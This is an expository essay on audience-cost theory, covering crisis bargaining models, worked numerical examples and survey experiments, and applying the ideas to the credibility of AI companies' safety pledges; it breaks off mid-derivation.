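# Audience Costs of Backing Down: From Crisis Bargaining to AI Safety Organizations

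## What audience costs are, and why they might reach AI organizations

An audience cost is the penalty a leader faces at home for taking a public stand and then abandoning it. Political scientists developed the idea to explain why one government would believe another's threat of war, when any government can make a threat and most would rather not carry it out.

On 22 October 1962, at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba at a country in the Western Hemisphere with full retaliation against the Soviet Union. He never had to carry out that threat. In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in which it pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell short. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge for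 cases where it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Both audiences had to judge whether the speaker would follow through once doing so became painful.

### Why words alone prove little

In what political scientists call crisis bargaining, each side tries to win a concession by showing that it would rather fight than yield. Each side most wants to know the other's resolve, meaning how much the other would bear to carry out its threat, but resolve is private. A government that would fight over an island has the same reason to sound determined as one that would not, so both make the same threats and a rival learns very little from them.

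Kennedy's threat is a fair example. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, noted that full retaliation for a single missile probably did not fit the strategy of controlled and flexible response that Kennedy's own defense secretary had set out less than six months earlier. Schelling could not tell whether Kennedy was bluffing, and wrote that "for all I know, the President meant it." Governments also make sincere threats and then change their minds when the time comes to act, so a rival has to doubt both what the speaker intends today and what the speaker will want next month.

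Some threats are believable on their own. When Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody thought he had rerun the calculations first, because countries defend their own soil. Schelling thought it was harder to make people believe threats to fight abroad, over places that "are just not worth a war." He had met Frenchmen who doubted that American troops would defend France. Similarly, a company's promise is easy to believe if keeping it is already profitable, but people need much more trust in the company if keeping it means forgoing profit.

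### The power to bind oneself

Schelling had worked out an answer ten years before. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that it came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of a famous book on game theory. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960, stated it as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

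His example is a man buying a house. The house is worth $20,000 to him, the seller knows this, and he would like to pay $16,000. If he simply announces that he will go no higher, the seller won't believe him, because the seller knows he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so he really would refuse it, and he can prove this by showing the seller the contract. If the forfeit were only $1,000, he would still pay up to $19,000, and a patient seller could hold out for that price.

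Schelling saw that the scheme can fail, because the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet. His remedy was to bet with many people at once, so that reaching them all would cost the seller too much. A national electorate is about as large a group as anyone could bet with, and no foreign government can pay it to release its president from a public statement.

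Schelling's other cases closely resemble audience costs, though he does not use the term. Union officials who want $2 an hour, and expect an offer of $1.60, persuade their members that the company can afford $2 and that a negotiator who settles for much less is incompetent. The company then knows that the officials could not accept $1.60 and keep their jobs. Diplomats similarly make public statements that stir up opinion against any concession. The tactic works only if the public knows both the opening position and the final settlement. A bargainer who has no public of his own may therefore try to keep the negotiations secret from the other side's public. If both sides bind themselves to incompatible positions, they reach no deal.

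Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) turned this idea into a formal model in which the cost of backing down grows as a public confrontation goes on. The article made "audience cost" a standard term.

The audience is the people who hear a stance and can withdraw something if the speaker drops it, such as voters, donors, staff, customers or allies. The counterpart is the party the speaker wants to influence. In the wage dispute, the members are the audience and management is the counterpart. In October 1962, Americans were the audience and the Soviet leadership was the counterpart. Schelling used "audience" differently. He described the 1955 resolution in which Congress committed the country to defending Formosa (now Taiwan) as a ceremony whose primary audience was inside the Soviet bloc. In the terms used here, those people were the counterpart,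 because the resolution was meant to impress them.

An adversary can also be the audience. Schelling thought Washington's most important reputation was with the Soviet leaders, who would take the next American threat less seriously if they scared the United States out of Berlin.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

The buyer's bet costs him nothing if the seller gives in, but other ways of showing that one is serious cost money whatever happens. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, calls the first method tying hands and the second sinking costs. A leader ties his hands by creating a penalty that he will suffer later if he fails to follow through, and audience costs are Fearon's main example. A leader sinks costs by spending money now, for instance on mobilizing troops, that he can't recover whether or not there is a war. An AI company ties its hands when it publicly vows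 to withhold a model until outside testers approve it, and it sinks costs when it spends heavily on security that no law requires.

Either method can persuade because an actor who did not mean it would be reluctant to use it. Fearon's model gave two results. First, in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing only its own strategy, leaders never bluff with either method, meaning they do not create or pay such costs and then fail to respond to a challenge. Second, leaders do better on average by tying hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Intuitively, a vow that works costs nothing, while mobilizing troops costs money even when the other side gives way at once. But a leader who has raised the cost of backing down will sometimes end up in a war he would otherwise have avoided.

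Fearon admitted that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in theory does not seem to operate in every real crisis. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, partly solved this problem. Mobilization sinks costs, because the state pays for it regardless, and it also ties hands, because a mobilized army is likelier to win and so makes fighting more attractive later. Once a model allows for both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. Fearon's two categories, sinking costs and tying hands, are better read as effects that a single act can have together.

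Audience costs are only one way of tying hands. An army that burns the bridge behind it ties its hands without involving voters. Schelling rated such physical arrangements highly and wrote that words "rarely do it." The 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin could not have stopped the Red Army, but if they had died there, no president could have backed down. Schelling also thought a nation could pledge its honor only so often. If Congress passed a Formosa resolution for every small territory it cared about, he wrote, it would "cheapen the currency."

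### What counts as an audience cost and what does not

Suppose a government demands a disputed island, threatens war and then backs down. The audience cost is what it loses by making the threat and then backing down, such as votes, a minister or its hold on parliament. The island isn't part of that cost, because the government would have lost it even if it had kept quiet.

The island is worth *v* to the government, a war would cost it *w*, and the audience cost of backing down from a public threat is *a*. A government that has said nothing will fight only if *w* is less than *v*. A government that has made a public threat will fight if *w* is less than *v* + *a*. So the threat changes what the government does only when the cost of war lies between *v* and *v* + *a*. Below that range it would have fought anyway, and above it the government backs down, losing the island and bearing the audience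 cost.

The stakes are reversed for a safety pledge, because a lab that promises to pause and then does not keeps the revenue it would have lost by pausing. It loses the trust, staff or business that people withdraw because it broke its promise. The pledge binds the lab only if that loss, plus the value the lab itself places on pausing, is greater than the revenue.

The same subtraction applies to people who leave. An advocacy group might reverse its view on a bill and lose a donor. If she would never have funded a group that had always held the new view, she left over the policy, and the lost donations are a cost of the policy. The audience cost is only the part of the loss that depends on the group having once taken a different position. This is hard to measure because the group can't observe how much support it would have had if it had held the new view from the beginning.

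### Threats, promises, positions and forecasts

Slantchev (2014), in lecture notes on credible commitment, defined a threat as a pledge to impose costs on an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to reward him if he complies.

Unlike threats in a crisis, AI companies' safety pledges are mostly promises about their own conduct. The most common form is the if-then commitment, in which a company pledges to apply a named safeguard, or to pause, once one of its own models reaches a named capability. The company can still gain from people relying on such a promise. A legislator may hold off on a law, an engineer may take a job there, or a rival may feel safe slowing down too. Because they act on the expectation that the company will keep its word, the company has a reason to make breaking it damaging to itself.

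Threats and promises deliberately bind the speaker, but policy positions and forecasts don't. A policy position is a view about what somebody else, usually a government, ought to do. An institute that says governments should license the largest AI models has not committed itself to doing anything. A forecast states only what the speaker expects to happen. Suppose a researcher gives even odds that AI will do most office work by 2030, then moves the date to 2040 after seeing new evidence. She has done what forecasters are supposed to do, but some readers, and perhaps a funder, will trust her less. The risk of losing that trust gave her no bargaining advantage, because nobody conceded anything to her in the belief that she would be embarrassed to change her mind. The same may be true of an institute that reverses a policy position.

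Positions, forecasts, promises and threats can overlap. A group that supports licensing holds a position. If it adds that it will campaign against any senator who votes the other way, it has made a threat, and like the union officials, it aims to look unable to retreat. A company that "expects" to publish a safety report before each release has said something between a forecast and a promise, and may be content with the ambiguity. Schelling warned that if a commitment has loopholes, the other side will expect its maker to use them. His example was the Berlin Wall. The Western powers had clearly committed themselves to their own sectors of the city but only vaguely to the city as a whole. When the Wall went up, they interpreted the vague commitment leniently, as the Soviets had probably foreseen.

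### Who watches AI organizations

The labs are the companies that build the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their audiences include employees, who can resign, customers, who can buy elsewhere, investors, who can sell, and legislators, who can replace a voluntary promise with a mandatory rule. Rival labs also watch, but mostly as counterparts, since a lab that pledges restraint often hopes the others will match it.

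Advocacy and research groups campaign for regulation or for a pause, test models, and publish forecasts and policy proposals. They depend on donations and credibility. Donors can stop giving, allied groups can stop signing joint letters, and officials and journalists can stop calling them.

Funders are the foundations and wealthy individuals who pay for much of that research and advocacy. Their grantees watch them more closely than anyone else does, but have the least to withdraw because they depend on the funder's money. Other donors and the press can embarrass a funder but can seldom reduce its wealth. In theory, then, a funder should face lower audience costs for changing its mind than a lab or a campaign group does.

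None of these audiences looks much like an electorate. A president faces one body of voters, who vote on a known date and have one obvious way to punish, while a lab faces scattered groups who want different things. Some of them gain when the lab breaks a pledge. An employee who holds shares, for example, may dislike the reversal but profit from it. A crisis also ends within days or months, while a safety pledge may have to hold for years as the technology, the staff and the competition all change.

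Does a lab, an advocacy group or a funder lose anything by reversing a stated position on AI, beyond what it would have lost by holding the new position from the start? If it does, is that loss a good thing? A penalty for reversing could make a safety pledge credible, but it could also keep an organization publicly loyal to a policy that its own people no longer believe in.

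## How the prospect of punishment makes a threat believable

A penalty for backing down makes a threat believable only if the rival can predict how the penalty will affect what the speaker does. Fearon analyzed this in his 1994 article for two governments in a public confrontation. He treated a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest won by whichever side holds out longer. In his version, holding out does neither side any harm in itself, but the side that gives up suffers a penalty that grows every day.

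### The choices and the payoffs

Two governments, North and South, want the same piece of territory. At every moment each can attack, quit or escalate. Escalating here means staying in the dispute, for example by repeating the demand or sending another ship. The crisis ends as soon as one side attacks or quits.

Özyurt (2014) restates the payoffs compactly in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*. The territory is worth *v* to each side. If South quits on day *t*, North takes the territory and South bears an audience cost of *c* for each day the crisis has lasted, or *ct* in total. If either side attacks, war follows and each side loses its own *w*. This loss is the cost of the war minus what the government can expect to win by fighting, so it already accounts for the prize, unlike the war cost in the earlier island example. War is always worse than never having entered the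 dispute.

Each government knows its own *w* but can only estimate the other's. In this model, a government with a low *w* is resolved. Everything else is public, including how fast each side's audience cost grows.

Suppose, for illustration, that the territory is worth 100, North's audience cost rises by 4 a day and South's by 2, and each side's war cost, *w*, is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. If North's war cost is 60, it would rather quit than fight on day 5, when its audience cost is 20. On day 15 its audience cost reaches 60, and from then on it would rather fight. North's preference changes only because its audience cost has risen; its war cost and the value of the territory stay the same.

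### How the days separate bluffers from fighters

Neither side attacks early on, because waiting may win the territory without a fight as long as the other side might still quit, and a war next week will be no worse than a war today. So a government that is not yet ready to fight chooses between quitting now and waiting a little longer.

Waiting one more day adds *c* to a government's punishment for quitting. But if the other side quits that day, the government gains *v* and avoids the punishment of *ct* it would have suffered by quitting. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that the other side quits that day is at least *c*/(*v* + *ct*). For North, this minimum is 4 in 100, or 4%, at the start and 4 in 140, or about 3%, on day 10. For South, it is 2% at the start.

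Özyurt derived these rates and showed that, in equilibrium, each side quits at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between quitting and waiting. A bluffing North would always wait another day if South quit any faster, and would give up immediately if South quit any more slowly. Each side's audience cost therefore determines how often the other quits. Because North has more to lose at home, South initially quits twice as fast as North.

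As the bluffers drop out, the remaining governments are increasingly likely to be willing to fight. Eventually the crisis reaches its horizon, the point after which neither side will back down. In the example this happens on day 18, when quitting would cost North 73 and South 37. North will fight if its war cost is below 73, and South will fight if its war cost is below 37. If both are still in the dispute, they go to war. The chance of that is 73% times 37%, or about 27%.

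If North quits at the rate given above, the chance that it is still in the dispute on day *t* is 100/(100 + 2*t*). The chance that it would never quit is the chance that its war cost is below 4*t*, which is 4*t*/100. The two chances are equal after about 18.3 days, and by then no bluffing Norths are left. If South quits at its own rate, there is a 58% chance that it is still in the dispute on day 18, but only a 37% chance that it would fight. Some bluffing Souths must therefore give way at the very beginning, and in the model the chance of this is 37%.

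North becomes more convinced that South would fight as South stays in the dispute. Before the dispute, North puts the chance at 37%. The estimate rises to 58% when South does not give way at the start and to 81% by day 10, and on day 18 North is certain. North can draw this conclusion without believing anything South says, because a bluffing South would probably have quit.

### Who backs down

North and South want the territory equally and face the same odds of an expensive war. Yet North is twice as likely as South to be a government that will never back down, only because its audience cost rises twice as fast. Fearon found that, in his model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down.

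That side also expects to do better. A bluffing North can expect to gain 37 on average, because South gives way at once 37% of the time and North can otherwise quit on the first day without penalty. A bluffing South can expect to gain nothing. Fearon concluded, as Özyurt notes, that both democratic and authoritarian leaders would want to be able to generate large audience costs.

More surprisingly, Fearon found that once a crisis has begun, observable differences in military strength and in interest in the prize have no direct effect on who backs down. The intuition is that both governments took these differences into account beforehand. If everybody knows that South has the weaker army, South will usually give way without a crisis. If South presses on anyway, it probably has some private reason to be willing to fight, and this offsets its known weakness.

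Fearon then suggested that democracies have stronger domestic audiences than dictatorships, since voters can remove a leader who embarrasses them. If so, democracies should back down less often and be able to signal their intentions more credibly and clearly. He thought this might also ease the security dilemma between democracies, in which each side's defensive preparations alarm the other.

In the example, if both sides have stronger audiences, as two democracies would, they find out sooner whether they will fight, but they fight just as often. If both sides' audience costs rise by 2 a day, the horizon comes after about 31 days, and if both rise by 4 a day, it comes after about 15. The chance of war is 38% in both cases, because doubling both rates only makes the crisis unfold twice as fast. If audience costs make democracies more peaceful with each other, they must do so in some other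 way, perhaps by helping democracies reassure each other before a crisis starts.

### What the theory takes for granted

Researchers have often treated the claim about democracies as the heart of the theory. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, argued that it isn't part of the theory at all. He was replying to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who had attacked the theory on the evidence of past crises, and he began by reducing Fearon's argument to a single conditional statement with five premises:

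1. An actor that backs down in a crisis suffers costs on top of losing what was at stake.
2. These costs increase as the crisis escalates.
3. They can become so large that the actor prefers war to a concession.
4. The actor has no other way of coercing its opponent.
5. Trying to coerce the opponent does not make it costlier for the opponent to concede.

If all five conditions hold, escalation can commit an actor to fighting. The risk of war then discourages bluffing, so the opponent can treat escalation as evidence that the actor is willing to fight, and may give way.

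None of the premises involves elections. Fearon called the link between democracy and audience costs a "plausible working hypothesis," and Slantchev thought that many empirical studies meant to test the theory had tested this hypothesis instead. He had also found the link hard to derive. In his earlier model, from *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* (2006), democratic leaders could generate audience costs only with the help of the media, and their ability to do so depended on how far the law protected the media from political manipulation.

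Slantchev also doubted some of the premises. The third is that leaders can raise their audience costs high enough to make war the better choice, and he thought they rarely could. The last two premises leave out much of ordinary diplomacy. Governments can talk in private or move troops, and a public threat can stir up the opponent's own public and make it harder for the opponent to concede, a case the political scientist Shuhei Kurizaki had already modeled. Slantchev had modeled another case, in which a clear threat prompts the opponent to take military countermeasures, so a government may do better to avoid clear threats.

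Slantchev also pointed out that Fearon assumed an audience would punish its leader without explaining why. Slantchev saw this as a gap but also as a strength, because the conclusions follow from any source of punishment that satisfies the premises. The audience could therefore be a company's staff or a charity's donors. For such organizations, the third premise is again the hardest to meet, because the loss must be able to grow larger than whatever the organization would gain by going back on its word.

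### An illustration: why higher audience costs can mean more war

Even if audience costs make threats believable, larger ones need not make wars rarer. A smaller game, with no time element, shows why. Tomz (2009) described it in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*. One leader decides whether to challenge another over something they both value. If he does, the other leader either concedes or resists. If the other leader resists, the challenger must either go to war or back down in front of his own public. The other leader will therefore believe the challenge if he thinks the challenger would find backing down worse than war.

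The numbers in this example are invented. The prize is worth 100 to the challenger. The target loses 100 if it concedes, 160 if there is a war and nothing if the challenger retreats. The challenger's payoff from war is equally likely to lie anywhere between −100 and 0, and only the challenger knows it. The challenger loses *a*, its audience cost, if it retreats after making a threat, and gets 0 if it makes no threat.

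If the target concedes, it loses 100 for certain. If it resists, its expected loss is 160 times the chance of war. It will therefore yield only if it thinks the chance of war is at least 100/160, or 62.5%.

Now suppose the audience cost *a* is 40. A challenger that meets resistance will fight if its war payoff is better than −40, which is true of 40% of challengers. Without an audience cost, none of them would fight, because every possible war payoff is worse than 0.

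In the equilibrium where challengers make threats, the target resists only some of them, and some of the threats are bluffs. If the target always yielded, every challenger would make a threat, but only 40% of them would fight. The target could then expect to lose just 64 by resisting, so it would stop yielding. If the target always resisted, nobody would bluff, because a bluffer would be certain to lose 40. The target would then have to treat any threat as genuine, and it would be better off yielding.

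The number of challengers who bluff depends on the target. The target will sometimes resist and sometimes yield only if the two are equally bad for it, which means that exactly 62.5% of threats must come from challengers who would fight. Out of 100 challengers, 40 would fight, so 64 make threats, since 40 is 62.5% of 64. The other 24 threats are bluffs, made by 40% of the 60 challengers who would not fight.

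Challengers who would not fight will sometimes bluff and sometimes keep quiet only if a bluff is worth 0 on average. A bluff gains 100 if the target yields and loses 40 if it resists, so it averages 0 when the target resists 100/140 of the time, or about 71%. The probability of war is the 40% chance that the challenger would fight times the 71% chance that the target resists, or about 29%.

With an audience cost of 20, the same steps give a lower chance of war. Only 20 challengers in 100 would fight, and 12 of the other 80 (15%) bluff, which makes 32 threats. The target resists 100/120, or 83%, of them, so the chance of war is 20% times 83%, or about 17%.

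In general the chance of war is *a*/(100 + *a*), which rises to about 38% as *a* approaches 62.5. Above that value, more than 62.5% of all challengers would fight. So even if every challenger makes a threat, the target expects war often enough to yield every time, and there are no wars. The table shows the outcomes of 1,000 disputes at four levels of audience cost.

| Audience cost | Challengers who would fight | Threats | Target yields | Challenger retreats | War |
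|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 320 | 53 | 100 | 167 |
| 40 | 400 | 640 | 183 | 171 | 286 |
| 60 | 600 | 960 | 360 | 225 | 375 |
| 70 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

As the audience cost rises from 20 to 40, the share of threats that end in war falls from about 52% to about 45%, because the target resists less often. But the number of threats doubles, because the higher audience cost makes 200 challengers who would have retreated willing to fight, and their presence allows 120 more to bluff.

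The change raises the challenger's average payoff from about 1.7 to about 5.7 and doubles the target's average loss from 32 to 64. A country could therefore want larger audience costs for itself even though they make war more likely.

The sudden drop to zero wars depends on the challenger knowing exactly what the target stands to lose. If the challenger had to guess, the drop would be more gradual. The bluffing also depends on the size of the penalty being fixed, which lets a challenger who won't fight make the same threat as one who will. In Fearon's 1997 model, leaders choose how large a penalty to create, and they never bluff.

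Larger audience costs do not necessarily lead to more threats. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) describes two opposing effects. Larger costs discourage a country from starting disputes if it expects its opponents to stand firm, but encourage it to start them if the costs make opponents back down sooner. In the example, the second effect is stronger.

The same reasoning applies to the campaign group that threatens to campaign against any senator who votes against its position. If its payoffs are structured like the challenger's and its donors would be mildly annoyed by its backing down, it will probably make more threats, and end up running more campaigns, than a group whose donors would not care. It can count on the senators giving way only if its donors would react severely.

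### When the side with the larger audience costs does worse

In these examples, the side with larger audience costs benefits from them. Özyurt showed that this can reverse. He kept Fearon's clock and payoffs but changed why some governments never quit. In Fearon's model, they never quit because retreat would be worse for them than war. Özyurt instead gave each government a fixed probability, *z*, of being "resolved", meaning that it will never back down, however bad a war would be. For instance, its leader may believe that politicians at home would refuse to ratify a concession. All other governments are "flexible", which means they quit when it suits them and can pretend to be resolved until then.

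A flexible government can now make itself convincing in two ways. It can stay in the dispute until its audience cost is so high that it would rather fight than quit. Or it can stay until every flexible government in its place would have quit, at which point the other side will conclude that it must be resolved. Özyurt finds that the side that can reach either point sooner has the advantage, and that the other side sometimes gives way at the start.

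A variation on the earlier example shows how the advantage can shift. The prize is again worth 100, and North's audience cost rises by 4 a day and South's by 2, but a war would now cost each side exactly 100, and both know it. North's audience cost equals the cost of war on day 25 and South's does on day 50, so by this route North reaches that point first.

The route through reputation favors South. North's steep audience cost determines how fast South quits, so South quits faster than North, and a South that hasn't quit earns a reputation for resolve sooner. The chance that South is still in the dispute falls as 100/(100 + 4*t*), and once it reaches *z*, only resolved Souths are left. If *z* is 20%, that takes 100 days. North reaches its point of no return on day 25, so North has the advantage, and South gives way at the start 60% of the time. If *z* is 60%, it takes about 17 days, so South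 has the advantage, and North gives way at the start 20% of the time.

In general, the side with the faster-growing audience cost has the advantage only if *v*/*w* is greater than *z*/(1 − *z*). It is at a disadvantage when the prize is small compared with the cost of war (low *v*/*w*), or when each side already thinks the other is probably stubborn (high *z*). In those cases the crisis ends when one side has proved its resolve, before audience costs have grown large enough to make anyone prefer war, so a fast-growing audience cost only penalizes each day spent bluffing.

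Özyurt did not think this refuted the theory, and he distinguished how large an audience cost is from how fast it grows. If both sides' costs grow equally fast, the side whose cost is larger from the first day always has the advantage, whatever the values of *v*, *w* and *z*, so only faster growth can backfire. He suggested that money already spent on mobilizing troops could produce a high starting level, and that a free press could produce fast growth by turning each escalation into political pressure more quickly. For an AI company, a contract with a fixed penalty for breaking a pledge would resemble the high starting level, while press attention that builds over months would resemble fast growth.

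Nobody can observe *z* directly, so it is hard to say which of Özyurt's two cases describes real crises. He also assumed that a government's stubbornness is unrelated to how much a war would harm it. That assumption removes the advantage that the side with stronger audiences always has in Fearon's model, and it probably isn't fully true of any real government. Still, his result shows that the advantage depends on where stubbornness comes from.

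### When both sides make public demands

Audience costs can apply to promises as well as threats. *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (Leventoğlu and Tarar, 2005) examines negotiators who publicly promise their constituents a particular result before talks begin. If breaking such a promise carries a political cost at home, making it gives a negotiator leverage, as it did for Schelling's union officials. But if both negotiators can make such promises and would face fairly similar costs for breaking them, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move leaves both worse off.

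For example, suppose two negotiators are dividing 100 and would normally agree on 50 each. If only one publicly promises to get 60, the other gives way and accepts 40. If both promise 60, they can't both deliver. Suppose they then settle on 50 each, but each loses 5 to public annoyance and ends up with 45. Each does better by making the promise, whatever the other does, because it brings 60 instead of 50 if the other hasn't promised and 45 instead of 40 if the other has. So both promise, and both get 45 when they could have had 50.

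In *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (2009), Tarar and Leventoğlu model disputes that can end in war. They assume that each side already knows everything about the other, so neither needs to signal its resolve. Leaders can still use public commitments to extract concessions, but when both sides do so, war becomes a possible equilibrium outcome. In Fearon's model, two governments may fight because neither can be sure of the other's resolve until it is too late to retreat. In Tarar and Leventoğlu's model, they may fight even without that uncertainty, because both have made compromise too politically damaging at home.

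Tarar and Leventoğlu saw this as a reason for secret negotiations. Constituents who never heard the demand cannot punish a negotiator for settling for less, so secrecy can benefit both sides here, not only a side with no public to answer to.

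## What audiences punish: the broken word, the policy or the recklessness

The models so far assume that an audience will punish a leader who retreats. But a voter could disapprove of him for different reasons. She may object that he broke his word. She may have wanted him to stop an invader, and would have been just as angry if he had never made a threat. Or she may think he was reckless to threaten war at all.

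Fearon's argument depends on voters punishing a leader for breaking his word, because that gives him a new reason to carry out a threat once he has made it. Voters who want an invader stopped give him a reason to fight whether or not he has made a threat, and voters who hate threats give him a reason not to make one.

### Why researchers use imaginary crises

Audience costs are hard to measure from history because of the selection problem. Leaders avoid threats they expect to abandon, so the largest audience costs seldom appear. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, describes the usual way around this. Researchers write a short story about a crisis and randomly choose whether each reader learns that the leader made a threat and backed down or that he stayed out. The two groups of readers are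 alike on average, so a gap in their approval of the leader comes from the difference between the stories. The audience cost is how much lower approval is among those who read that he backed down.

### Threatening and then retreating

Tomz designed the experiment that most later researchers adapted. In 2004 he surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,127 American adults online, all of whom read that a country had sent its military to take over a neighbor. He randomly varied background details, including the invader's strength, motives and type of government and whether the invasion would affect the safety and economy of the United States, so that the results would not depend on any one of them.

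Half the respondents read that the president stayed out, and the other half read that he threatened to act and then did nothing. The invader won in both stories. Of those who read about the empty threat, 49% disapproved of how the president handled the situation, compared with 33% of those who read that he stayed out. The audience cost was therefore 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 10 to 22 points.

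Tomz also varied how far the president went before retreating. Respondents punished the president more if he had already used some force, but Tomz found no sign that adding a show of force to the verbal threat increased the punishment for retreating. This fits poorly with Fearon's model, in which the audience cost of backing down rises as a crisis escalates, even before any fighting.

Levy, McKoy and colleagues report in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015) that 72% of Tomz's respondents gave the president's inconsistency as their reason for disapproving. The share falls to 61% after excluding those who thought him incompetent for misreading the situation. Most were worried about the country's reputation for resolve, and a minority simply valued honesty.

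Tomz then asked whether politicians expect voters to react this way. With three Stanford students, he interviewed 75 members of the British House of Commons in the summer of 2006, and 47 of them took part in a version of the experiment. Of those who read about a prime minister's empty threat, 59% expected most British voters to disapprove, compared with 15% of those who read that he stayed out. The groups had only 27 and 20 members, so the interval around the 44-point gap is wide, from 19 to 66 points. The politicians may have overestimated public disapproval, since slightly less than half of Tomz's American respondents disapproved of the empty threat.

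He also asked the British politicians whether a democratic leader or a dictator would be more likely to lose power after backing down. Forty-six percent chose the democratic leader, 32% the dictator, and 22% saw no real difference. Those who chose the dictator said that he has nobody to share the blame with and depends on looking strong. This weakly supports Fearon's suggestion that democracies have stronger audiences.

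### Whether tougher words raise the price

The choice of words might raise the political penalty for retreat even if a show of force doesn't. Trager and Vavreck tested this in autumn 2006 as part of a large survey of Americans, reported in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011). Their first experiment had 10,400 participants, with 744 to 818 in each of the groups compared here. In the scenario, a foreign government massed troops on the border of a smaller neighbor and invaded it a week later, and the United States never sent troops.

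Approval was 40% when the president had said from the start that the United States would stay out, 25% when he had said it "will not tolerate" the invasion, and 16% when he had said that the American military would protect the smaller country. The vague threat thus lowered his approval by 15 points and the specific one by 24, and the difference between the two was statistically significant.

Trager and Vavreck concluded that presidents can control the size of their audience costs before any fighting starts, contrary to what Tomz's results had suggested. This partly supports one of the premises Slantchev listed. They compared different threats made once, at the start, and did not test whether a president who repeats the same threat for three weeks incurs higher audience costs than one who makes it once.

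Their second experiment, with 2,500 participants in October 2008, bears on another of those premises, that backing down can hurt a leader more than going to war. Some participants read that the president had promised to protect the smaller country and then fought for a year, losing more than 4,000 American troops. Forty percent approved of him if the campaign failed, and 55% if it succeeded. If he had made the same promise and then backed down, 24% approved. So a president who cared only about approval would prefer a war he was certain to lose to a retreat.

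That conclusion needs some caution, because the dead soldiers were fictional and real presidents care about more than approval. The penalty for backing down can also be measured against either staying out or fighting. Staying out won 35% approval. Approval for backing down was 11 points lower than that, 16 points lower than for losing a war and 31 points lower than for winning one. The comparison with staying out matters to a leader deciding whether to make a threat. Once he has made it, he has to compare backing down with fighting.

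The specific promise carried a penalty of 24 points in the first experiment and 11 in the second. Trager and Vavreck warned against comparing the two directly because they had framed the crises differently. In the second, for example, participants also read that a full-scale war would probably cause 2,000 to 5,000 U.S. casualties. The size of an audience cost in any of these studies therefore depends a good deal on the details of the scenario.

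The president's party made no difference to the audience cost, but it strongly affected how people judged war. When a war failed, 53% disapproved of a Republican president and 34% of a Democratic one. When the president stayed out, the pattern reversed among independent voters, a small group in this sample, with 65% disapproving of a Democrat and 23% of a Republican. Trager and Vavreck argue that voters know too little to judge the decision itself, so they rely partly on what they already believe about the leader. If a Republican chooses peace, voters assume that he had good reasons, but they suspect that a Democrat who does so was merely reluctant to fight.

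### Breaking a promise to stay out

If audiences dislike inconsistency itself, they should also punish a leader who promises peace and then goes to war. Levy and colleagues gave the example of Abraham Lincoln, who promised in his first inaugural address not to invade the Southern states and authorized an offensive in Virginia within four months. They called this "backing in," as opposed to "backing out" of a threat.

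They recruited 2,226 Americans between June and August 2014 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The participants were younger, more educated and more often male than the population. The scenario was close to Tomz's, but they varied both what the president said and what he did. The table shows the share who approved in the four groups that heard no reason for the president's conduct, each with about 370 people.

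| What the president said | He sent no troops | He sent troops |
|---|---|---|
| The United States will stay out | 51% | 41% |
| The United States will send troops if the attack continues | 29% | 53% |

To isolate the effect of breaking one's word, Levy and colleagues compared presidents who took the same action. Of two presidents who sent no troops, the one who had threatened to send them scored 22 points lower, and of two who sent troops, the one who had promised to stay out scored 12 points lower.

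Audiences punished the broken promise less than the broken threat, and the difference was statistically significant. Levy and colleagues suggested two possible reasons. People may have heard "will stay out" as "will stay out for now." They were also more likely to assume, without being told, that a president who went to war after promising peace had learned something new.

### Separating the broken word from the threat

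Tomz compared a president who made a threat and then backed down with one who did neither. Audiences could disapprove of the first president for breaking his word or for making the threat at all. In a 2016 experiment, the political scientists Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger separated an inconsistency cost, for breaking one's word, from a belligerence cost, for getting involved in a conflict at all (Ashworth and Ramsay, 2022, *The accountability of politicians in international crises*). Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the standard theory may overestimate how much audiences care about consistency.

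One way to split the penalty is to add a president who makes the threat and carries it out, and so is belligerent but keeps his word. The belligerence cost is the drop in approval from staying out to following through, and the inconsistency cost is the further drop from following through to retreating. In Levy and colleagues' results, the belligerence cost is 51 − 53, or −2 points, so by this measure people did not object to the threat. The inconsistency cost is 53 − 29, or 24 points, and the two add up to the full penalty of 22 points.

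But this subtraction mixes in the policy. The president who followed through also sent troops to stop an invasion, which many people may have wanted whatever he had said. Levy and colleagues' fourth group, which read about a president who sent troops after promising not to, makes it possible to separate the two. Suppose that keeping one's word adds *k* points of approval, making a threat subtracts *t*, and sending troops adds *f*, all measured from a baseline *b*. The four results then give four equations:

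- staying out: *b* + *k* = 51
- backing in: *b* + *f* = 41
- backing out: *b* − *t* = 29
- following through: *b* + *k* − *t* + *f* = 53

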